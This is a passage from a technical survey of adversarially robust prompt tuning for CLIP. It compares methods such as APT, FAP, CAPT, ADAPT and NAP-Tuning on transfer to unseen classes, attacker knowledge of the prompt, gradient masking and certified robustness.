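Here $L_x$ is the sensitivity of the prompted image encoder to its input. They measured a $q$ of about 0.0001, which makes the denominator practically 1. The bound then guarantees only that the embedding moves no more than the encoder's sensitivity allows. The loop doesn't amplify the attack, but the theorem doesn't prove that the loop reduces it.

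The same measurements suggest that the method hardly works as a loop, because the image embedding is already within two millionths of its final position before the first update. That update still raises accuracy on textures from 38.5% to 54.5%, so the improvement must come from the new class vectors. The method essentially adjusts the text prompt to the image, as CoCoOp does, while the effect of the visual tokens stays nearly constant. In an ablation, running the two networks once in sequence, without the loop, lowered robust accuracy by less than one point on each of two datasets.

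### The methods side by side

Every result below is an average over 11 datasets with 16 shots, under PGD at 1/255. The last two columns give clean and robust accuracy. Asterisks mark rows that can't be ranked against the others because their settings differ too much.

| Method | What is trained | Parameters | Image encoder | Training | Result | FAP in the same comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
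| FAP | visual tokens and a map to text tokens | 0.42 million | ViT-B/32 | 10 epochs, 2 PGD steps | 65.3% / 34.6% | same |
| ER-APT | tokens laid out as in FAP | about as FAP | ViT-B/32 | 10 epochs, 2 steps on 9 perturbations | 66.6% / 36.2% | 65.3% / 34.6% |
| Prompt distillation* | tokens in both encoders, plus a temporary teacher's | about 0.25 million, calculated without the teacher | ViT-B/16 | 50 epochs, 2 PGD steps | 75.7% / 48.4% | 75.3% / 45.3% |
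| NAP-Tuning* | tokens and TokenRefiners | not reported | ViT-B/32 | 90 epochs, 5 PGD steps | 69.1% / 44.9% | 61.1% / 35.7% |
| Closed loop* | text tokens and two small networks | not reported | ViT-B/32 | 10 epochs, 2 PGD steps | 72.7% / 65.1% | 65.3% / 34.6% |

Only FAP and ER-APT use the same setting. Distillation uses an encoder with smaller patches and trains for five times as many epochs, so its result should be compared with the retrained FAP in its own row. NAP-Tuning trains for longer against a stronger attack and is tested on 1,000 ImageNet images instead of the full set. The closed loop's score depends on random views that the other methods don't use.

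### When a prompt becomes an adapter

Prompts are better identified by what remains after training than by frozen weights, since all five methods leave CLIP's original weights unchanged. FAP, ER-APT and distillation leave a fixed list of vectors, however those vectors were produced. Stored class vectors still work, and the encoders' layers run as before with a few more tokens.

NAP-Tuning fails this test because a TokenRefiner is a function that must run on every token of every new image, between layers that the original model connected directly. Researchers usually call a small trained network inserted into a frozen one an adapter, which is a better name here. NAP-Tuning could also add many more parameters than FAP. If every layer has its own refiner with a hidden layer as wide as the token, the two encoders together gain about 20 million parameters, nearly a quarter of the size of the image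 encoder. A hidden layer of 64 units would reduce this to about 2 million, still almost five times FAP's total.

The closed loop is a hybrid of prompt tuning and adapters. The encoders still receive prompt tokens, but trained networks, which Liu and colleagues call adapters, compute those tokens anew for each image. Stored class vectors no longer suffice, because the text encoder has to process every class again for each view. With ImageNet's thousand classes and 32 views, that means 32,000 text descriptions per image.

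Whether NAP-Tuning counts as prompt tuning matters because it determines which methods to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues present it as an advance over other prompt methods, and it is clearly more robust than those methods under AutoAttack. But they attribute the gain to the refiners, which they say supply the capacity for adversarial training that ordinary prompts lack. If so, the result is evidence for adding trainable layers to a frozen encoder but little evidence for prompts, and the right comparison is with other ways of adding a few million parameters, such as low-rank weight updates.

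## Robustness on classes and datasets not seen in tuning

Most of the results so far are for classes used in tuning the prompt. But CLIP is useful largely because users can type in new class names at any time, and a defense that protects only the tuned classes loses this advantage. Even on clean images, prompts tuned with CoOp generalized poorly to new classes.

### Three transfer tests

Researchers test transfer in three ways:

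1. **New classes.** They divide the classes of one dataset into a base group and a new group, tune on the base group and test on both.
2. **Other datasets.** They tune on one dataset, usually ImageNet, and test on others with their own class names.
3. **Shifted images.** They tune on ImageNet and test on other kinds of pictures of the same classes, such as sketches or newly collected photographs.

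The baseline in each test is a hand-written prompt on the same frozen encoder. In most of these experiments, that encoder is the robust backbone, fine-tuned on ImageNet with TeCoA. It has some robustness on every dataset even without a learned prompt, so only the difference from the baseline measures how well the prompt transfers. In the ImageNet tests, the "new" classes are new only to the prompt, because the backbone was already fine-tuned on them.

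Only a context shared across classes can be used in the first two tests, which include classes absent from tuning. To recognize a new class, the user puts the learned vectors in front of its name and runs the text encoder. Class-specific contexts have no vectors for a new class, and a linear layer has no output for it. Both can be used in the third test, where the classes stay the same.

### Why a prompt overfits to its classes

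Tuning a shared context moves the vectors of all classes, including those absent from tuning. The training loss constrains only the vectors of the base classes, so it does not control where the others move.

Adversarial tuning probably adds a second problem. The training attack shifts the image embedding along the differences between base class vectors, and the prompt learns to withstand shifts in those directions. An attack on two new classes shifts the embedding along the difference between their vectors, which may be a direction that tuning never covered. If this is right, tuning on many varied classes should transfer better than tuning on a few similar ones.

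### APT after tuning on ImageNet

Li and colleagues tuned a single shared context vector on 100 images per ImageNet class and tested it on ten other datasets at a budget of 4/255. Average robust accuracy rose from 10.4% to 12.1%, and clean accuracy from 31.4% to 32.5%. By comparison, tuning on 16 images per class from the target dataset adds about ten points of robust accuracy.

The gain is also uneven across the ten datasets. Robust accuracy on pets rose from 14.6% to 21.9%, which accounts for more than two fifths of the total improvement. The other nine datasets gained 1.1 points on average. A learned pixel border, tuned on the same images, reached 11.2%.

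For the shifted images, Li and colleagues used 16 images per class and four context vectors. These are the robust accuracies:

| What is tuned | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | Sketches | Artistic renditions | ObjectNet (unusual views) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (hand-written prompt) | 10.28% | 7.49% | 7.21% | 5.80% | 1.15% |
| Linear layer | 12.90% | 9.52% | 5.05% | 4.55% | 0.86% |
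| Class-specific context | 9.49% | 6.65% | 4.83% | 3.57% | 0.61% |
| Shared context | 12.33% | 9.04% | 8.04% | 6.97% | 1.49% |

The shared context adds 2.1 points on ImageNet and an average of 1.0 on the four shifted datasets, so about half of a small gain carries over. The linear layer does best on ImageNet and on the new photographs, which resemble ImageNet most, but falls below the hand-written prompt on the other three shifted datasets. Starting from the class names seems to protect the shared context from a similar drop.

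### CAPT: staying close to frozen CLIP

One remedy is to penalize the tuned model for drifting away from the original. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, introduced CAPT, which learns tokens in the first nine layers of both encoders and keeps a frozen copy of CLIP as a reference. Let $p$ be the tuned model's predicted probabilities and $p_0$ the frozen model's. For a clean image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$, CAPT minimizes

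$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \lambda\big[(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(x'),\, p(x)) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(x'),\, p_0(x))\big]$$

The first two terms resemble FAP's loss. The third draws the prediction for the attacked image toward frozen CLIP's prediction for the clean one. The weight $\alpha$ changes from image to image, and Yang and colleagues intend it to reflect how reliable each model is. Their formula for it simplifies to

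$$\alpha = \frac{p_y(x)}{p_y(x) + p_{0,y}(x)}$$

where the subscript $y$ marks the probability of the correct class. This does the opposite of what they intend. If the tuned model gives the correct class 90% and the frozen one gives it 10%, then $\alpha$ is 0.9, and training mostly follows the model that is wrong. Either the published formula has the two models swapped, or CAPT relies most on frozen CLIP where it is least reliable.

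The reported transfer is nevertheless far better than APT's. After tuning on ImageNet at 4/255, CAPT averages 19.7% robust accuracy on the ten other datasets. (The paper's average of 20.1% includes ImageNet.) Without the frozen reference it averages 17.5%, so the reference accounts for only about two of the nine points gained over the untuned model. On satellite images, robust accuracy falls from 11.0% to 2.0%. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to the large difference between these images and ImageNet.

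CAPT's clean accuracies make its results hard to accept as they stand. It raises clean accuracy from 39.6% to 65.7% on ImageNet and from 20.3% to 61.2% on food photographs, which were not in its tuning data. When Chen and colleagues tuned FAP on ImageNet with a TeCoA backbone and the same budget, it scored 40.3% on ImageNet and 22.8% on food, and its robust accuracy on the ten datasets averaged 11.9%. CAPT uses more tokens per layer and more training images than that FAP run, but these differences seem too small to explain a gap of almost 40 points on food. An independent run of CAPT and FAP on the same backbone would show whether the gap is real.

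### MoAPT: several prompts instead of one

Zhao and colleagues think a single prompt overfits because it cannot match the variety of attacked images, so their MoAPT (called AMPT above) mixes several. They first compared using several prompts with lengthening one. On five datasets, two prompts of 16 vectors each were 3.9 points more robust than one prompt of 32, and four prompts of 16 were 4.3 points more robust than one of 64.

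Most of the benefit seems to come from having several prompts. On Caltech101, a dataset of common objects, eight equally weighted prompts raised robust accuracy from 56.8% to 59.2%, and the network that sets the weights added 0.9 points. That network is trained only on the tuning classes, so its weights might work poorly for new ones.

To test transfer, Zhao and colleagues tuned prompts on all of Caltech101 and tested them on nine other datasets with perturbations of 4/255. MoAPT and APT both did worse than untuned, hand-written prompts. Robust accuracy averaged 4.9% for MoAPT, 3.4% for APT and 6.7% for the hand-written prompts. Clean accuracy averaged 18.4%, 14.8% and 27.4%, respectively.

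Even MoAPT's lead over APT is doubtful. About 70% of it comes from a satellite image dataset, where MoAPT scores 11.4% on clean images, 10.7% under PGD and 10.6% under AutoAttack. The dataset has ten classes, so a model that gave nearly every image the same label would produce similar scores. On the other eight datasets, MoAPT leads by half a point.

These results also support the idea that the variety of the tuning classes matters. On the same nine datasets, the hand-written prompts average 6.7% in both papers. Li and colleagues' APT prompt, tuned on ImageNet's thousand classes, raises robustness slightly to 8.4%, while Zhao and colleagues' APT prompt, tuned on about a hundred classes from Caltech101, roughly halves it to 3.4%. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two prompts also differ in length and training data.

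### ADAPT: robustness that fades as tuning continues

Chen and colleagues tracked the loss while tuning a prompt on the base classes of Caltech101. The loss on attacked test images fell or stayed level for those classes but rose for new classes. The gap between the attacked and clean losses also kept widening for the new classes, while staying nearly constant for the base classes, so the prompt was losing robustness on new classes in addition to any general loss of accuracy.

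They call this robust generalization overfitting, to distinguish it from the better-known robust overfitting, in which the loss rises on new images of the training classes. Robust generalization overfitting appeared at every learning rate they tried from 0.001 to 0.004 and with 50 to 200 epochs, though its size varied. They measured loss in this check, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a defender could preserve by stopping training early.

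Their explanation is that the prompt learns pseudo-robust features, which resist attacks on the base classes but mean nothing for others. They illustrate this with a toy example of two classes, bird and non-bird, and two features. The first feature is the real difference between the classes, and the second is a shortcut:

| | Bird | Non-bird |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base data | (1.5, 3.0) | (−1.5, −3.0) |
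| New data | (1.5, −3.0) | (−1.5, 3.0) |

In the base data, the group centers lie 6 apart along the shortcut and 3 apart along the real feature, so a classifier that relies on the shortcut is harder to attack. A classifier that gives the shortcut twice the weight of the real feature scores the average base bird at $1.5 + 2 \times 3 = 7.5$ and the average new bird at $1.5 - 2 \times 3 = -4.5$, which is on the wrong side of zero. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, ordinary adversarial tuning had 0% robustness on the new data.

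The example shows the problem is possible, but it assumes the shortcut reverses completely. The classifier also fails on unaltered new birds, so the failure is not specific to attacks.

ADAPT tries to keep the prompt away from shortcuts by letting other prompts learn them first. It trains a target prompt for later use and two decoys:

1. Attack a batch of images using the current target prompt.
2. Pick one decoy at random. Train it to classify the attacked images correctly while pushing its class vectors away from those of the hand-written prompt.
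3. Train the target prompt on the same attacked images, with one penalty for moving away from the hand-written class vectors and another for pointing in the same direction as the decoy.

If $t$, $t_d$ and $t_H$ are the class vectors of the target, decoy and hand-written prompts, and a bar marks the average over classes, the target's loss is

$$\mathrm{CE} + 30\,\|t - t_H\|_1 + 0.05\,\cos^2(\bar t,\, \bar t_d)$$

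The defender discards the decoys after training, so ADAPT needs no more computation than APT at test time. Training ADAPT on ImageNet took 9.7 hours, compared with 5.8 for APT.

### How close new classes come to seen ones

Chen and colleagues tuned each method on 16 images per base class, using the robust backbone. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, averaged over 11 datasets. The methods in the last two rows use learned tokens in both encoders.

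| Prompt | Base classes, 4/255 | New classes, 4/255 | Base classes, 1/255 | New classes, 1/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written | 44.5% / 14.6% | 42.2% / 16.1% | 54.4% / 40.1% | 55.6% / 41.6% |
| APT | 58.6% / 27.4% | 30.1% / 11.0% | 71.5% / 55.3% | 44.0% / 31.7% |
| ADAPT | 60.0% / 27.5% | 39.0% / 15.7% | 72.8% / 57.9% | 51.0% / 38.0% |
| FAP | 58.0% / 28.0% | 39.8% / 16.2% | 72.4% / 57.3% | 56.6% / 43.3% |
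| ADAPT with visual tokens | 56.8% / 28.5% | 41.4% / 17.8% | 72.2% / 56.6% | 61.2% / 45.9% |

Compared with the hand-written prompt, APT nearly doubles robust accuracy on the base classes at 4/255 but lowers it by about a third on the new classes. ADAPT recovers most of that loss but remains slightly below the hand-written prompt on both measures, so text-only tuning is still worse than no tuning for new classes.

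The version with visual tokens improves on the hand-written prompt, but it is almost 11 points less robust on new classes than on base classes at both budgets. The hand-written prompt does slightly better on the new classes than on the base classes, so the new classes are not inherently harder. At 4/255, the version with visual tokens gains 13.9 points of robustness over the hand-written prompt on base classes and 1.6 on new ones. Under AutoAttack, its lead on new classes shrinks to 0.6 points, averaged over the ten datasets other than ImageNet.

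One extreme case, a dataset of satellite images, strongly affects the averages. On this dataset, APT's robust accuracy is 54.8% on the base classes and 5.3% on the new ones, while ADAPT reaches 26.6% on the new classes. Without this dataset, ADAPT's average lead over APT on new classes falls from 4.7 to 3.0 points.

The ranking holds on other encoders. On an encoder trained with FARE, another adversarial fine-tuning method, robust accuracy on new classes is 21.0% for the hand-written prompt, 13.5% for APT, 20.3% for ADAPT and 25.7% for ADAPT with visual tokens. On a larger TeCoA encoder, ViT-L/14, the figures are 40.0%, 32.5%, 38.0% and 40.8%.

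ADAPT has almost no advantage over APT when the tuning data is ImageNet. Averaged over ten other datasets, its robust accuracy is 11.72% and APT's is 11.70%, while the version with visual tokens reaches 12.13%. On shifted images, ADAPT leads APT by 0.2 points. The gap may be small because a prompt tuned on a thousand varied classes has little overfitting for ADAPT to remove.

### Do the decoys remove shortcuts?

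The ablation suggests that much of ADAPT's benefit comes from staying close to the hand-written prompt, as in CAPT. With the penalty that keeps it close but without the decoy penalty, new-class accuracy is 37.5% clean and 13.2% robust. This accounts for more than four fifths of ADAPT's clean gain over APT and almost half of its robust gain. The decoy penalty provides most of the rest of the robust gain, so it helps regardless of what the decoys have learned.

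Chen and colleagues looked for shortcuts in real embeddings by learning to split each one into a part useful for the base classes and a remainder. On new texture classes, the remainder had 15.0% robust accuracy and the base-useful part had 10.7%, which they take as support for their account. But the whole embedding scored 18.5% on those classes with the hand-written prompt. Removing the base-useful part therefore lowers accuracy on the new classes, which would be surprising if that part contained only shortcuts.

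They also prove a guarantee for new classes. It assumes that every image embedding splits into a semantic part and a shortcut part of length at most $B$, and that the hand-written class vectors contain no shortcut component. The tuned prompt then classifies an image correctly if

$$\gamma > 2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{sem}} + 2B\,\varepsilon_{U}$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin by which the hand-written prompt gets the image right, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{sem}}$ is the farthest that tuning has moved any class vector, and $\varepsilon_{U}$ is the largest shortcut component in any tuned class vector. The condition requires the hand-written prompt to be right already, so the theorem can never guarantee higher accuracy than that prompt has on the same images. It describes how tuning can avoid doing harm, which is roughly what text-only ADAPT achieves.

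### Prompts that change with the image

A prompt computed from the test image might depend less on the tuning classes. Liu and colleagues tuned their closed-loop method on ImageNet and tested it on other datasets at 1/255, using standard CLIP. Its robust accuracy was 81.7% on pets and 55.4% on flowers, compared with 43.9% and 26.8% for FAP. These scores depend on the random views that inflated the method's earlier results, and the attack used only ten PGD steps.

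In the same comparison, SCC, a test-time defense with no tuning on ImageNet, scored 76.7% on pets and 54.6% on flowers, so the closed loop's result may depend little on what it learned from ImageNet. Methods like SCC adapt to each test image without labels, so they avoid overfitting to a set of tuning classes.

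## Testing fixed prompts against attackers who know the prompt

A prompt learned before deployment stays the same for every test image. An attacker who obtains it has the complete classifier and can attack it like any other network, while an attacker without it has to guess the class vectors. The same defense can therefore score very differently depending on how much the attacker in the test knows.

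### Six attack prompts against six inference prompts

Li and colleagues measured this effect before they trained any prompt. They used six untuned prompts, each in turn as the inference prompt, and attacked it through all six with 100 rounds of PGD. These are the robust accuracies in percent, averaged over 11 datasets. Each row is an inference prompt, and each column is an attack prompt in the same order:

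| Inference prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Class name only | 9.97 | 10.47 | 10.53 | 10.62 | 12.18 | 11.25 |
| 2. "a photo of a" | 11.32 | 10.40 | 10.59 | 10.67 | 13.61 | 12.56 |
| 3. "an image of a" | 11.16 | 10.47 | 10.42 | 10.71 | 13.40 | 12.36 |
| 4. "this is a photo of a" | 11.45 | 10.55 | 10.70 | 10.61 | 13.81 | 12.61 |
| 5. Random letters | 9.52 | 9.72 | 9.73 | 9.77 | 8.53 | 9.59 |
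| 6. Random digits | 9.89 | 10.16 | 10.16 | 10.23 | 11.07 | 9.40 |

The lowest number in each row marks the strongest attack. In five of the six rows, that attack uses the same prompt as inference. The exception is the row for "this is a photo of a", where the attack using "a photo of a" is stronger by a negligible 0.06 points.

An attacker who guesses the wrong prompt loses less than a point if both the guess and the real prompt are sensible wordings. The loss is larger, up to 3.26 points, when the attacker uses random letters against a model with an English prompt. One would expect this from the expression $(w_i - w_j)\cdot\Delta$. The attacker looks for a shift $\Delta$ that closes the gap between two classes, and similar wordings give similar class vectors, so nearly the same shift works for all of them.

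*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) argues that adversarial images computed with a single prompt often overfit to its phrasing and fail against alternatives such as "An image of a". Li and colleagues' figures show almost no such effect. When the classifier uses "an image of a", an attack computed with "a photo of a" leaves 10.47% accuracy, and an attack computed with the classifier's own prompt leaves 10.42%. But their scores are at the level of the robust backbone, and attacks on standard CLIP may depend more on the wording.

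### A learned prompt is harder to guess

Training moves the class vectors much further than rewording does, so guessing the wrong prompt should weaken the attack more. Li and colleagues tested this on APT's prompts, trained on all the data, at a budget of 4/255. With the shared context, robust accuracy is 24.8% when the attacker uses the learned prompt and 35.3% to 37.9% when the attacker uses one of the six untuned prompts. With class-specific contexts, it is 27.0% for the learned prompt and 42.0% to 44.2% for the untuned ones. The larger difference makes sense because a class-specific context can move each class vector separately.

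An evaluation could easily overstate APT's robustness by attacking it through the wrong prompt. The hand-written prompt keeps 10.3% accuracy against an attacker who knows it. APT improves on that by 14 points when the attacker knows its learned prompt, but the gain would appear to be 25 points if a tester attacked APT through "a photo of a", the default in much CLIP code.

Relying on a secret prompt would be risky despite this difference, because all six of the wrong prompts were untuned. An attacker who knows that the defender used APT could train a similar prompt on similar images, which would probably give class vectors closer to the real ones. Li and colleagues did not try this, so the 10 to 13 points that secrecy adds for a shared context are an upper estimate.

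### AdvPT's uninformed attacker

AdvPT's original evaluation depended on this kind of secrecy. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker all the weights of both encoders, but no knowledge that the prompt had been tuned. Of their two main attacks, PGD pushed the image embedding away from its original position, and AutoAttack pushed it away from the text description of the correct class.

The first three score columns in the table come from that evaluation. The last comes from the NAP-Tuning paper, in which Zhang and colleagues let the attacker use the learned prompt. All scores are for ViT-B/16.

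| Dataset | Undefended, PGD at 16/255 | AdvPT, PGD at 16/255 | AdvPT, AutoAttack | AdvPT, AutoAttack at 1/255, prompt known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers | 6.4% | 37.4% | 23.3% | 0.1% |
| Pets | 24.4% | 41.9% | 7.2% | 0.1% |
| Food | 14.0% | 38.8% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| Scenes | 14.7% | 35.7% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Textures | 11.1% | 39.7% | 28.9% | 0.2% |
| Satellite images | 22.2% | 55.4% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
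| Human actions | 9.1% | 27.2% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | 6.6% | 19.9% | 11.0% | 0.1% |

The first column again shows that this PGD attack is weak, since undefended CLIP still scores 6% to 24% at a very large budget, and 20% to 50% with the larger ViT-L/14. AutoAttack reduces undefended CLIP to 0.0% on every dataset with both encoders.

PGD also gives a misleading ranking of the two encoders. With AdvPT's prompt, ViT-L/14 does better than ViT-B/16 on all eight datasets under PGD, but worse on seven of the eight under AutoAttack. On pets, ViT-L/14 with AdvPT scores 68.7% under PGD, its best result on any dataset, but 3.3% under AutoAttack, tied for its worst.

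The AutoAttack column seems to show that AdvPT improves on a baseline of zero by 4 to 29 points. This comparison treats the two models differently, though. The undefended model uses a hand-written prompt, which the attacker also has. AdvPT's model uses a learned prompt that the attacker doesn't know about, so the attack aims at the wrong class vectors. With the prompt known, AdvPT's accuracy is at most 0.2% on these datasets, at a budget of only 1/255. AdvPT's apparent robustness to AutoAttack therefore came almost entirely from the attacker's ignorance of the prompt. (The paper doesn't state a separate budget for the original AutoAttack test, but it is unlikely to have been smaller than 1/255.)

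Zhang and colleagues checked whether AdvPT's gains under PGD came merely from seeing more labeled data. They trained a linear layer on clean images from seven of the datasets. It averaged 86.9% clean accuracy but only 7.5% under PGD, compared with 14.6% for undefended CLIP and 39.4% for AdvPT. So AdvPT's prompt learned something about attacked images, most likely where this particular attack sends their embeddings. The training images came from the same attack at half the budget, and since the attack doesn't use the prompt, it moves test images in much the same way.

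### When the attacker doesn't have the model

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial image using another network and hopes it also fools the target. Zhang and colleagues' original evaluation of AdvPT included a transfer attack called RAP, with a ResNet-50 as the other network. Under this attack, accuracy averaged over the eight datasets was 50.3% for undefended ViT-B/16 and 59.6% with AdvPT. This 9.4-point gain is slightly smaller than AdvPT's 10.2-point gain on clean images, so the results show no protection beyond the benefit of fitting the datasets better.

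In the NAP-Tuning paper, they ran two newer transfer attacks, CWA and AGS, alongside direct attacks by someone who has the learned prompt. These are averages over 11 datasets for ViT-B/16, recalculated from the individual scores because some of the printed averages don't match them:

| Attack | Undefended CLIP | AdvPT | NAP-Tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.3% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| CWA (transfer) | 57.6% | 68.2% | 71.5% |
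| AGS (transfer) | 50.0% | 59.0% | 68.1% |
| PGD at 1/255, prompt known | 6.0% | 4.4% | 49.9% |
| AutoAttack at 1/255, prompt known | 0.0% | 0.1% | 48.9% |

AdvPT and NAP-Tuning are only three points apart under CWA, a transfer attack, but 45 points apart under PGD with the prompt known. Transfer attacks are realistic when an attacker can't obtain the model, but CLIP's weights are public. Results from transfer attacks are therefore weak evidence of how well a prompt would defend against someone who has downloaded the encoders and found the prompt.

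### Gradient masking

Knowing the prompt doesn't guarantee a strong attack, because PGD also needs useful gradients. Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes the gradient uninformative without removing the perturbations that fool the model. PGD then fails, and the model appears robust until another search method finds them. The cause can be a step with no gradient (such as rounding), randomness, or a loss so flat that its gradient rounds to zero.

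There are several standard checks:

1. **Increase the budget.** Accuracy should keep falling and eventually reach the level of guessing. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform gray square.
2. **Try transfer attacks.** An image built on another model should do less damage than one built on the model itself.
3. **Attack without gradients.** A method that only queries the model should not beat PGD.
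4. **Spend more computation.** Extra steps and restarts should soon stop making a difference.
5. **Change the loss.** A large drop in accuracy under a different loss suggests that the first one was giving poor gradients.

A fixed text prompt creates few opportunities for gradient masking because it adds no randomness and does not change the image encoder through which the gradient passes. The main risk is that CLIP's low temperature flattens the loss.

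Li and colleagues tested APT against attacks with different losses. The shared context kept 39.4% accuracy under TPGD, which pushes the prediction away from the clean prediction without using the label. Accuracy was 24.8% under PGD, 22.2% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which directly targets the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, and 19.7% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack result is the best estimate of robust accuracy of the four, and it is five points below APT's headline score.

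The drop from PGD to AutoAttack is probably not specific to APT. APT's score falls by a relative 20%, and the hand-written prompt's falls by 17%, from 10.3% to 8.6%. PGD seems to miss some harmful perturbations whichever prompt the model uses. APT still leads the hand-written prompt by 11 points under AutoAttack, compared with 14 under PGD.

Li and colleagues also present the attacks through the six other prompts as evidence against gradient masking. If the learned prompt were masking its gradients, an attack through a different prompt might avoid the problem and do more damage, but none did. This test is weak because using the wrong prompt weakens the attack by at least ten points, so the test could detect masking only if masking weakened the attack even more. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by five more points, which this test missed.

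NAP-Tuning adds trained networks inside the encoders, which gives it more ways to mask gradients, but it does well on these checks. Direct attacks lower its accuracy far more than transfer attacks do, and AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, lowers it by only a percentage point more than PGD.

### Budgets larger than the training budget

Most methods with visual tokens train at 1/255 and report their main results at the same budget. An attacker is free to use a larger one. On the flowers dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained NAP-Tuning at three budgets and tested each version at four:

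| Training budget | Clean | Tested at 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 96.1% | 86.5% | 67.0% | 17.1% | 0.1% |
| 2/255 | 94.2% | 87.2% | 75.3% | 38.1% | 1.3% |
| 4/255 | 87.5% | 79.2% | 75.7% | 55.9% | 11.8% |

Compared with training at 1/255, training at 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by 8.6 points and raises robustness at 4/255 by 38.8 points. Training at 2/255 seems like a good trade-off, since it lowers clean accuracy by two points and is at least as robust at every perturbation budget. These results are for a single dataset on which NAP-Tuning does unusually well, so the trade-off could be worse on others.

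In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested older prompt designs, also trained at 1/255. On pets, FAP's robust accuracy fell from 30.2% at 1/255 to 22.8% at 2/255 and 12.3% at 4/255. A visual-only prompt fell from 17.3% to 4.0% and then 0.3%. These scores probably measure transfer to new datasets. Liu and colleagues say they tuned the models on 16 images per class from each dataset, but the clean accuracies are identical to those of their ImageNet-tuned models.

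FAP's accuracy on textures falls suspiciously slowly, from 14.3% at 1/255 to 10.5% at 4/255. Li and colleagues measured 11.6% at 4/255 on the same dataset for a hand-written prompt on the robust backbone. If both figures are right, a small prompt trained at 1/255 on standard CLIP is nearly as robust at 4/255 as an encoder whose weights were adversarially fine-tuned. That is possible, but a weak attack would produce the same pattern.

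### Running only part of AutoAttack

In those tests, Liu and colleagues ran only the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack and left out FAB and Square Attack, as Zhou and colleagues had done in evaluating FAP. They say they did this to save computation and to follow earlier work. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it is the part of AutoAttack best suited to detecting gradient masking. The two remaining attacks are still better than ordinary PGD, but a score from them is best read as an upper limit on the score under the full AutoAttack.

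A milder shortcut is to test fewer images. Li and colleagues ran the full AutoAttack but reduced the ImageNet test set to 5,000 images. This makes the ImageNet score, one of 11, less precise without weakening the attack.

Liu and colleagues argue that their closed-loop method can't mask gradients, because every operation in it is differentiable and the gradient passes through the whole pipeline. But differentiability rules out only one cause of gradient masking. The method's random views also weaken ordinary PGD, a problem that a fixed prompt without random views doesn't have.

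### Is attacking with the inference prompt already adaptive?

Adaptive attacks have broken many defenses that first looked strong, so reviewers often ask for them. Li and colleagues reply that their evaluation is already adaptive, because APT adds only the tuned text prompt and they tested throughout with the strongest attack, which uses that prompt.

This reply is mostly right for a fixed text prompt. At test time, APT only supplies different class vectors. An attacker who has them faces an ordinary differentiable classifier, whose loss PGD directly maximizes, with no hidden mechanism that a more sophisticated attack would need to account for. AdvPT supports this point, since giving the attacker the prompt was enough to remove its robustness.

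The reply addresses what the attacker knows but not how well the attacker searches for perturbations. AutoAttack used the same information as PGD but lowered accuracy by another five points. Li and colleagues also report average accuracy separately for each attack. A real attacker could try several attacks on the same image and would need only one to succeed, so accuracy against the combination would be lower than against the strongest attack alone, unless that attack already fools every image the others do.

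The APT paper also considers an attacker who can tamper with the prompt by adding learned text. It places this attacker outside its threat model, which is reasonable for a defense against altered images. It predicts that APT would still help by neutralizing some of the tampering, but does not test this.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack

All the scores so far measure robustness only to the attacks tested. A certified defense proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the prediction, even if the attacker knows everything about the model. *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad et al., MICCAI 2024) uses learned prompts to get such a guarantee for frozen medical vision-language models.

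The guarantee comes from randomized smoothing, a technique that works with any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the image and add different Gaussian noise to each.
2. Classify every copy.
3. Answer with the most common class.

If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class would get at least a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half, the answer can't change for any perturbation whose ℓ2 length is below

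$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The ℓ2 length is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90% of the votes, $R$ is 0.64.

The proof needs no assumptions about the classifier, but it is useful only if the classifier still classifies noisy images correctly, which medical models like these usually don't. Older remedies retrain the model on noisy images or put a denoising network in front of it. PromptSmooth learns a text prompt that makes the frozen model more accurate under noise. On a pathology dataset with two classes, the model without a learned prompt had 50.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25, about the same as guessing. With PromptSmooth, certified accuracy was 73.8% at that radius and 65.2% at a radius of 1.5.

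Those radii are small when an attack can change every pixel. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 color image by 1/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.52. Even the 1.5 certificate therefore does not quite cover every attack at 1/255, and covering 4/255 would take a radius of 6.1. More noise gives a larger radius for the same share of votes but makes the image harder to classify.

The guarantee also requires more computation. The true share of votes is unknown, so the defender must estimate a safe lower limit from a sample. If the true share is 80%, then 1,000 noisy copies certify a radius of about $0.7\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence, and 100,000 copies certify about $0.83\sigma$. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues derive how the radius grows with the number of copies and conclude that a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual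 number is enough, with minimal loss. Even that takes far more computation than a model with APT's prompt, which needs only one pass through the image encoder.

A text prompt is limited against noise, as it is against attacks, because it can't change the noisy images' embeddings. *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, which presents the follow-up PromptSmooth++, reports that the text-only version struggled at high noise levels. The few-shot version of PromptSmooth++ learns visual and text prompts together.

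## Adapting the prompt to each test image

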